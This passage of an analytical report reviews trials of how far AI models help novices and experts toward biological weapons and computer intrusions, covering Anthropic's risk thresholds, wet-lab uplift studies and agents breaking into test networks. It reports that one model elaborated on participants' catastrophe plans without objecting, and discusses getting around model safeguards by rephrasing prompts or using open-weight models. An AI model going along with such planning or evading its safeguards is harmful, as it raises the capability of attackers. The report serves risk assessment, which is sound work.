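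Anthropic also had the model write the procedure by itself five times, and it averaged 4.0 fatal errors, so the biologists who used it did no better than the model alone. Five runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that general training in biology added little to what the model could do. A beginner who left everything to the model might have made about as many fatal errors. A specialist who could find and fix those errors would have the most to gain.

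In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without objecting. Specialists in virology and in defence against biological weapons got much further, consistently producing largely feasible scenarios.

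Not all of that difference is due to the AI, because experts can find credible routes without it, as Anthropic acknowledges. The experts rated the model's help on a scale of 0 to 4. The median was 2, which meant that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for help comparable to that of a world-leading expert. Several experts independently observed that the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that it might seem this way partly because people don't recognise errors outside their own field.

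Later tests gave mixed results. In June 2026, Anthropic published results for a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5. In chemistry, the model performed better the more scientific expertise its user had, which would favour experts. A biology exercise suggested the opposite. Six PhD-level biologists were each paired with someone skilled in using AI, and each pair had the model and 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

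Anthropic took the generalists' top two finishes as a sign that the model had cancelled out the advantage of specialist knowledge. But if the two kinds of pair were equally good, generalists would still take the top two of six places by luck one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although graders could not reliably tell which submissions were theirs. The specialists' remaining advantage came from noticing technical details and alternatives that others missed, including a trade-off the model had not flagged.

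Neither exercise included pairs without AI, so the scores measure how well people did with it, not how much they gained from it. Specialists would probably have been well ahead without AI. If so, the generalists gained more, and AI levelled performance between two kinds of highly trained biologist. That doesn't show AI would close the much wider gap between biologists and people like Zhang's philosophy graduates, particularly as each pair had an AI expert to help.

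Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to try to design a harmful agent with Mythos 5.1, using instructions similar to the experts'. The fellows' plans were rated only marginally feasible, while the experts rated their own largely feasible. The fellows found that they needed their knowledge of the subject to get useful information from the model. More generally, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried those errors into their plans.

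The most recent results come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026 and quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The card describes two research exercises, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth metals. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These opinions are weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide. A team with expertise in bacteriophages produced the highest-rated report, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

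### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses these tests to decide whether a model has crossed either of two thresholds. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known kind of chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and then use it. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon.

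Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached CB-1. In the summary of its September 2026 system card, it states plainly that Mythos 5.1 has this capability, but in the detailed section it says that it is hard to be fully confident and that it assumes so to be safe. The evidence is mainly the model's own scores on virology tasks and experts' opinions of its advice. Anthropic has not shown that people with a science degree can make a weapon with the model's help. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company released the public version of the 5.2 model with strong biology safeguards, and approved organisations can apply for the version with fewer restrictions.

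Anthropic judges that no model has yet crossed the CB-2 threshold, but it has become less sure. In June it called the decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models, and thought that AI might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It was somewhat more definite in September about Mythos 5.1, which rarely came up with new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed it. He also doubts that this way of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

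Under the wording still in force in April 2026, a model crossed Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it significantly helped attackers, such as a team with expert backing, produce a weapon that could be far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that month that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making such teams more productive. It had intended the threshold to describe a much larger change, like having constant access to a world-leading expert, and planned to reword it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new wording among its policy changes.

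Under the new wording of CB-2, AI can help experts a great deal without crossing the threshold. Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", but that it did not cross CB-2. Focusing on whether AI can replace specialists makes sense, because replacement would let teams succeed that could never have recruited the right specialist, but it makes CB-2 a poor measure of how much AI helps experts.

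### Do experts gain first?

Some results above suggest that AI helps experts before it helps beginners, so expert uplift is the earlier warning. An expert can already do most of the work, so AI that solves one difficult problem may be enough to change the outcome, while a beginner needs help with every step. Experts can also benefit from an unreliable model because they can discard its bad suggestions. If this is right, a developer that tests only beginners will find little or no uplift for years while its models become more useful to trained attackers.

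Suppose a procedure has 18 points at which an error would make it fail, as in Anthropic's virus trial. Suppose also that, without AI, a specialist gets each point wrong 5% of the time and a beginner a third of the time, and that each new generation of AI halves everyone's error rate.

| Errors remaining | Specialist succeeds | Beginner succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All (no AI) | 40% | 0.07% |
| Half | 63% | 4% |
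| A quarter | 80% | 21% |
| An eighth | 89% | 46% |

The first generation adds 24 percentage points to the specialist's chance of success and only 4 to the beginner's. In a trial of ten beginners, probably none would succeed. By the third generation the order has reversed, with 10 more points for the specialist and 26 for the beginner.

This depends on the assumption that AI removes the same fraction of everyone's errors. If people can hand the work to the AI instead, beginners gain first, as in the five-step attack. An AI that got each point wrong 10% of the time would give a beginner a 15% chance of success, but would only save the specialist time.

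There is some evidence that beginners gain more and some that experts do. Zhang's novices would often have done best by copying the model's answers, and Anthropic's biologists did no better than the model they were using. In those cases users could add little to what the AI did alone, so expertise below the level of a specialist helped little. Experts seem to gain more in open-ended planning, because the models keep making errors that only knowledgeable users catch. Gains among experts may therefore be the earlier sign that AI can help develop a new weapon, while novices already benefit on questions about known biology.

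That would also explain why Anthropic's models first reached CB-1, the threshold about people with basic training, even though AI should help experts first according to the early-warning argument. CB-1 is about known weapons, for which much of the knowledge has been published, while CB-2 is about weapons nobody has made. Making something known is easier than inventing something new, so AI could help experts before beginners with each task and still reach CB-1 first.

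To test the argument, researchers would need to give the same task to beginners and experts, both with and without AI. The table shows which of these four groups each study included.

| Study | Beginners without AI | Beginners with AI | Experts without AI | Experts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 trial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
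| Anthropic, virus procedure | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, crop disease | No | No | No | Yes |

Only OpenAI's trial had all four, and it found larger gains for experts. That supports the argument, but the difference was uncertain and the model is now several generations old. A single trial also cannot show what happens first. That would take at least two trials with the same people and tasks but models of different ability. Comparing Zhang's novices with Anthropic's biologists doesn't resolve this, because the novices mostly answered questions while the biologists wrote a procedure. A difference between their gains could come from the task as easily as from the people.

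A beginner trial that finds no uplift is therefore weak evidence about experts. An expert trial is not a reliable forecast for beginners either, because experts may be using skills that the AI cannot supply, including practical skills that beginners have to learn in a laboratory and that written plans don't test. Even if experts gain first, a later gain among beginners could be more dangerous because there are far more of them.

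There is also a little evidence from real users. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Trained people would plausibly be among the first to attempt advanced work with AI. But scientists also have many more legitimate reasons to ask such questions than other people, and a company may find a scientist's detailed requests easier to recognise as dangerous than a beginner's vague ones.

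## Does AI get beginners through the laboratory work?

AI models from mid-2025 mostly did not get beginners through the laboratory work. In the largest trial so far, about 6% of beginners completed the core laboratory tasks, and those with AI were no more likely to do so than those without it. AI did seem to help beginners get started, get further and learn one practical skill sooner. Some researchers think the rest failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, which may be slow to change, while others blame bad advice from the AI, which has already improved.

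### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong and colleagues' trial compared 77 novices who had AI and the internet with 76 who had only the internet. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in all. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences and about a third from other technical fields, so many had some book knowledge of biology, but hardly any had practised it.

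Each task came with a goal but no instructions. Participants had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, which models the work of making a virus from its genetic code.

| Task | Success with AI and internet | Success with internet only |
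|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. This is weaker evidence than the full comparison, because leaving out people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment creates. People with AI also learned to grow cells about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

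Nine people completed all three core tasks. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about four would have completed all three. So the successes were concentrated in a few capable beginners, rather than everyone having the same small chance. Some of this pattern is due to dropouts, who counted as failing every task they left unfinished.

Because so few people finished most tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. Even at the top of the interval, if 10% of novices could do a task without AI, about three-quarters would still fail with AI.

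AI users also got further into the tasks they didn't finish. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each one except the last step in assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate leads would be, because people had to pass the early steps to reach the later ones, so an early lead carries through to the rest. In a model of how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

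Much of the benefit may have come from getting started sooner. In the DNA task, people with AI ordered their first materials earlier than the internet group, but they were no more likely to order the right ones.

The participants' opinions were a poor guide to these results. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos can show hand movements that are hard to describe.

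### Did some beginners gain more than others?

Hong and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of AI depended on the user's earlier experience of biology (p = 0.27), experience with AI (p = 0.12) or nonverbal reasoning (p = 0.90). People who scored higher on the reasoning test did better at growing cells, and the relationship was about as strong in the AI group as in the internet group. AI therefore did not appear to make up for lower ability.

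These tests are very weak. They cover only cell growing, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Suppose the researchers had split the participants into more and less experienced halves. The trial would have been likely to detect a difference only if AI had helped one half about 44 percentage points more than the other. AI would have had to raise success by something like 36 points in one half and lower it by 8 in the other.

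The participants were also too similar to show much about how novices' gains compare with those of trained biologists. On a 30-point survey of biology experience, 84% scored 10 or less, so the comparison was between complete beginners and near-beginners.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller study got a more encouraging result for AI, but it had too few participants to be conclusive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Over three days, they tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein.

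Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still have appeared about one time in four. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes in total. The report lists three for the other group, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two.

Specialists also helped anyone in either group who got stuck. This let the researchers watch people attempt every stage, but it probably hid some of the difference AI made.

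The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. Early sessions used a version of ChatGPT that could handle speech and video, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. An expert would have ignored that instruction at once, but a beginner has to work out whether the machine, the instructions or their own understanding is at fault. The o1 model did not have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

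### Lack of practice or bad advice?

Many people read the Active Site result as evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge is the barrier for beginners. On this view, AI can tell beginners what to do, but it can't give them manual skill or the ability to spot unhealthy cells. This would explain why AI helps beginners so much more on written tasks than it did in the trial. It also implies that better models would help beginners only a little, at least until AI or robots can do the physical work.

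The results don't fit this explanation well. If practical skill were the main obstacle, AI should have helped most with the work that people do on a computer. But the AI group's largest lead was in growing cells, which depends heavily on clean technique and on judging cells by eye. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it hard for that reason, but more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it. AI gave no advantage in assembling DNA, a task that begins with a problem to solve on a computer.

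Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked more closely at that task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026. They used the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. Before doing any physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable way of joining them. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to succeed, so nearly all the failures seemed to have happened during the physical work.

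But many of those 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose the right pieces but an unsuitable way of joining them. Only 29 had an approach that could have worked, so the success rate in the laboratory was as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

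In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice about these choices. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement could matter more for beginners than for experts, since part of an expert's advantage is knowing what to ask.

This is good evidence that bad advice held people back, but the 41% is probably too high as an estimate for all novices, because the people who chose a workable approach may also have been more careful or able than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how many of the others would have failed in the lab even with a workable approach.

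By a rough estimate, better advice could have doubled the AI group's success rate. If all 60 people had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA correctly instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group.

The effect on the whole core sequence would have been smaller. Only 14 of the 77 people with AI produced the virus. If that number had stayed the same, at most 18% could have completed the sequence, even if everyone had assembled the DNA perfectly. Practical skill also remained a barrier in the DNA task, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed.

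Both explanations are partly right, but for different people. Of the 65 people with AI who failed to assemble the DNA, 17 never requested materials, 31 used an approach that couldn't work, and 17 failed despite having a workable approach. Better advice would have helped the 31 most directly. It may also have helped some of the others, because an AI that correctly diagnoses a failed attempt can save a beginner from repeating it.

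### Is inexperience a good safeguard?

SecureBio's scientists think that governments and companies rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from holding a pipette to a leading scientist's intuition, which makes very different skills look like a single large barrier. They estimate how long each kind of skill takes to learn.

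| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the skills near the top of the table. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures tolerate mistakes. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Jia and colleagues concede that expert judgement takes years to develop and usually requires a mentor, but they doubt that every dangerous project needs it.

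Their times are estimates from experience, which the Active Site trial partly tests. After eight weeks without a teacher, about 80% of participants could measure out small volumes accurately and 62% could keep human cells growing. This supports the claim that people can learn basic skills in weeks. But only 15% produced the virus and only 6% completed all three core tasks, which suggests that someone can learn each basic technique and still be far from able to combine them.

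The argument that inexperience is a real safeguard is that 94% of the trial's participants failed under easier conditions than an attacker would face, so more would presumably fail in a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials that included everything they needed, and models with the safety filters off. An attacker would have to obtain all of this without attracting attention. The trial also simplified some of the work and let people attempt tasks separately, without relying on their earlier results. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that scientists generally consider the virus in the trial simpler to make than some dangerous ones.

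Examples of students and hobbyists are also less worrying than they seem, because most students learn with a supervisor who notices their mistakes, and hobbyists can ask for help openly. A lone attacker whose procedure fails for no obvious reason needs judgement that Jia and colleagues agree takes years to acquire.

AI doesn't yet seem to supply that judgement reliably. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, giving them the evidence available at the time and asking what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't used it.

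If a short hint is enough, someone who knows which hint to give will get much more from the same AI, which would favour experts. But the benchmark scores agents on whether they agree with what the laboratory decided, even though a different choice might sometimes have worked as well. Choosing the next step in original research is also harder than following a published procedure.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is more positive about AI's ability to solve practical problems. On written questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts with PhDs. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions that included photographs of the kind a struggling novice might take. These results are compatible with the poor scores on LabBench. Troubleshooting questions describe the problem, while Reilly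 and colleagues left the agents to work out which evidence mattered, as beginners in a laboratory often have to do. Beginners may also not send photographs. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image.

AISI also reports that in its internal studies, novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and does not say how novices without AI did. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between heavier use and success, though their estimate was too uncertain to rule one out. Such a relationship would be hard to interpret, because persistent people may both use AI more and succeed more, whether or not AI helps them.

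Inexperience looks like a strong barrier to someone who wants results within weeks, a weak one to someone prepared to train for years, and weakest against people who already have the training for some other reason. AI could shorten the time a determined beginner needs. The six-day gain in growing cells in the Active Site trial tentatively suggests this, but the trial's eight weeks were too short to show whether such gains add up over a year.

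### The missing trials

As of December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have tested whether AI helps experts or partly trained people with physical laboratory work of this kind, or to have given novices 2026 models. Active Site considers its own result fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models had no large effect, and wants to repeat the trial with newer models and with other groups, such as PhD students.

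The most important group to test may be partly trained people, such as laboratory technicians, recent biology graduates and scientists from neighbouring fields. Many of them have the manual skills that the novices lacked but would struggle to design the work themselves. An example based on the DNA task shows why they could gain a lot from better advice. The novice's chances come from the reanalysis, and the others are invented. The example also assumes that a 2026 model would lead anyone to a workable approach 95% of the time.

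| Person | Chance of a workable approach without good advice | Chance of success at the bench | Overall success without good advice | Overall success with good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 48% | 41% | 20% | 39% |
| Technician | 48% | 85% | 41% | 81% |
| Expert | 95% | 85% | 81% | 81% |

Good advice doubles the chance of success for both the novice and the technician, but the technician gains 40 percentage points and the novice only 19. The technician ends up as capable as the expert, who gains nothing because the task was already within their ability. A trial that included only novices and experts would miss the technician's gain, which is the largest.

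Experts might gain more on harder work. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, and experts in neighbouring fields to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. AI can also contribute new ideas to laboratory work. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes that made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. The study didn't measure how much such suggestions would help people at different levels of skill.

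Evidence from working scientists suggests more modest gains. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Good advice doesn't make cells grow faster, so experiments still take time. Speed may also be the wrong measure of danger, since an attacker could still succeed if the work took a year instead of six months.

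Much of the newer work tests the AI by itself. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. Tests like this can show whether a model still makes the mistakes that misled novices in 2025, but not whether a novice would ask the right question, believe the answer and follow it correctly.

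Trials with people are slow. Righetti's article for METR says that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. AI companies launched four leading models while it was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months, and points out that adding another model costs little once a team has recruited its participants.

A repeat of the trial may also need to be larger. If 2026 models would raise novices' success at assembling DNA from 18% to 32%, as in the estimate based on the reanalysis, a trial of the original size would detect the improvement only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, researchers would need about 290 novices, and even more participants to find out whether technicians or experts gained more.

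## Can beginners with AI hack like professionals?

A beginner with an AI agent can probably now break into a system that has known weaknesses and nobody guarding it. Most beginners could not do this with the chatbots of 2025. Agents have since broken into better-protected test networks, though active defenders have stopped many of their attacks. Much less is known about how much better professional hackers do than beginners when both use the same agents.

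### The trial with chatbots

Aguirre and colleagues at RAND ran their trial between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which wanted to know how AI affects attackers below expert level. The 157 participants therefore ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. They worked on three attack chains, which tested network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half the participants had leading chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

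On the easiest chain, novices gained 18 percentage points with AI and technical participants gained 5, which suggests that AI narrows the gap between them. Novices who finished a challenge also did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times faster for technical participants. But the speed gains, like most of the trial's other estimates, were not statistically significant.

The trial was too small to show who gained more. If half the participants were novices and everyone tried the easiest chain, each tier would have had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. With groups that size, the trial was likely to detect a gain among novices only if it was at least around 30 points. A 13-point difference between the two tiers' gains would occur by chance roughly 40% of the time.

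The speed figures are also hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, those people lowered the AI group's average speed, and the real gain was larger than the measured gain.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started. "Execution" uplift would help them at every step. The distinction matters because an attacker has to complete the whole chain, and in a hypothetical chain of six steps, a novice with a 50% chance at each step would finish 1.6% of the time.

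| What AI does | Gets past the first two steps | Finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 1.6% |
| Raises the first two steps to 80% (onboarding) | 64% | 4% |
| Raises every step to 70% (execution) | 49% | 12% |

Onboarding makes the bigger difference early on, but execution gets three times as many people to the end. Some of the pattern in the trial may arise because only people who answered the early questions could try the later ones, so the researchers had less data on later steps and less chance of finding a gain there. Onboarding could also matter more outside a trial, where someone who gets started and stays interested can practise for months. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

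Almost nobody finished the harder chains in the eight hours they had, with or without AI. Refusals played some part. Half of the AI users had a request refused, and 40% of those users needed three or more follow-ups. But most AI users who had no requests refused also failed. A chatbot could suggest what to do at each step, but the participant had to carry it out, recognise whether it had worked and explain any failure well enough to get useful advice. A long chain gave participants many chances to get one of these things wrong.

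### The same challenges with an agent

In a retest soon afterwards by Sperisen and colleagues, also at RAND, an agent solved every one of the harder chains in under an hour. The agent, Claude Code, ran the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models that were on public sale in April 2026, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung.

The total cost of under $20 may be slightly too low, because in one case a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target. In real attacks, a company that only partly cleans up after a break-in may likewise make the next break-in easier for another attacker's agent.

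The models were newer than in the trial, and the AI was now doing the work itself. A university hacking competition helps to separate the effects of these two changes, because people and agents tackled the same new challenges with the same models. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 competitors an AI assistant for 24 hours and studied 2,299 of the messages they exchanged with it. Most competitors had expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. They typically ran the commands it suggested and reported back within 23 seconds, and they turned down fewer than 1% of its suggestions.

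The beginners in this competition were already trying to delegate to the AI, but they had to pass information back and forth themselves, and they often left out details the model needed. On harder challenges, people who knew little about hacking got stuck on approaches that could not work, and some just kept asking the assistant for the answer.

Agents using the same models did much better. The best one scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, after running for about four hours at a cost of under $100. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 would have come third. An agent running Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models RAND's participants had as a chatbot, would have come fifth. So some of the ability seen in the 2026 retest was probably there during the original trial, but the trial could not have shown it because every step had to pass through a person.

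Better models also solved more challenges. Averaged over four agent designs, Sonnet 4.5 solved 49% and the older, smaller Haiku 3.5 solved 15%. The second-place finish somewhat overstates how well the agents did, because it was the best result from the 12 combinations of agent and model that Tang and colleagues ran, with up to three attempts at each challenge. Two agents designed for such competitions did considerably worse than the general-purpose ones, which could install whatever tools they needed.

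### Would a real beginner get the same result?

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that these abilities are now available to anyone who can install Claude Code. That inference is reasonable, but the researchers who typed the instructions knew that each challenge had a solution and could tell whether a process had hung or was just slow. There is very little evidence from actual beginners using agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent to attempt a national competition's benchmarks. The student explored many strategies quickly, but one person's results cannot show what beginners in general would achieve.

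Better evidence exists for the stage between advice and delegation, in which the AI writes the code and the person runs it. Che, Poveda and colleagues tested this in *Script Kiddie Uplift* with 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight tasks. ("Script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's programs.) Novices with code from mid-2025 models got 0.88 of a step further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). A task-by-task comparison of the two groups pointed the same way but was not statistically significant.

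Weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best ones, but that figure may overstate how much AI helped them catch up. If Che and colleagues classed people as weak by their scores without AI, some of them had probably scored below their usual level and would have improved anyway.

An agent also needs somebody to direct it to the right target. In a study reported by SC Media, an agent worked for an hour and made about 500 tool calls without finding a weakness that a human analyst found and used in about five minutes. The researchers concluded that agents do well when they have a clear target and enough direction, but tend to repeat a method that has already failed. A challenge like RAND's provides the target and the goal, whereas a beginner has to choose both, with thousands of real organisations to pick from. The beginner can, however, give up on a difficult target and try another.

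Beginners may have trouble getting a fully capable agent, too. OpenAI's public models refuse many requests for help with attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts written to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards seem to hinder people with little skill in using AI the most. In the university competition, people new to using AI for security work accounted for 91% of the errors caused by safeguards, though they made up at most 54% of participants.

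Beginners can avoid this obstacle by using open-weight models. AISI found that in 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in hacking, and that the gap had since narrowed. It warned that open-weight models might not catch up as quickly with the jump in ability that came with closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview in spring 2026. If they do, beginners will be able to run agents similar to today's best without safeguards in less than a year.

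### Targets with defences

RAND's targets were passive and known to be vulnerable, so the retest shows less about well-run networks, but many real targets are also unpatched and unmonitored. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses.

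AISI has since tested agents against harder networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

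*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI gave the models only an objective, and they worked out their own experiments and built their own tools without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Someone with no hacking skill could type the objective and pay the bill. This supports the claim that a person's own skill no longer limits what they can attack much more strongly than the RAND retest does.

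Zorz lists several ways in which AISI's test falls short of a real attack on a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to a warning. One standard Windows protection was turned off, and the software lacked recent security updates. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The models also began with a connection to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

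GPT-6 Astra showed clearer limits when the security company Irregular tested it on real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products. It solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top tier. It had no success against fully hardened targets.

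The model scored 52% on evasion tasks, which involve getting past defences, and its predecessor scored 51%. Scores for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100% between the two models. Avoiding defences may therefore be a separate skill that is improving more slowly, and most hacking challenges don't test it. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests on realistic networks published in June, found a similar weakness in earlier agents. They completed a fair share of the tasks and could alter an attack to get past a machine's defences, but they left warning signs when defenders were active. Their results also varied widely from run to run.

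Active defenders can greatly reduce an AI attacker's success. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. Depending on the network, the attacker succeeded on 41% to 100% of the targets without defenders and 0% to 55% with them. In a military exercise, it took over all 16 machines when there were no defenders and none when there were. In a company network, the defender cut the attacker's speed to about a third and nearly halved the number of machines it took over.

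These defenders had some advantages. In the smaller networks the attacker had only an hour, so a defence that caused enough delay counted as complete protection. Some defenders also had full control of every machine from the start, which few companies would give an AI. Many of the authors work for firms that sell security products or exercises, and the attacks used models from before GPT-6 Astra. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which AI defenders fixed 54.3% of weaknesses and AI attackers got into 28.3% of systems, but the defenders' lead disappeared once they had to work under operational constraints.

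When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had a smaller model defend the company network, it detected the attacker ten times sooner than the larger model did. But it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. A beginner with an agent might therefore get into many organisations that have security software but nobody competent to act on its warnings.

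### What skilled hackers gain from the same tools

A test cannot distinguish professionals from novices if the agent solves every challenge. A useful comparison would use tasks that the agent cannot always do alone.

The largest set of figures comes from the Hack The Box competition in November 2025, in which people directed the AI teams' agents. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares these teams with human-only teams at different ranks.

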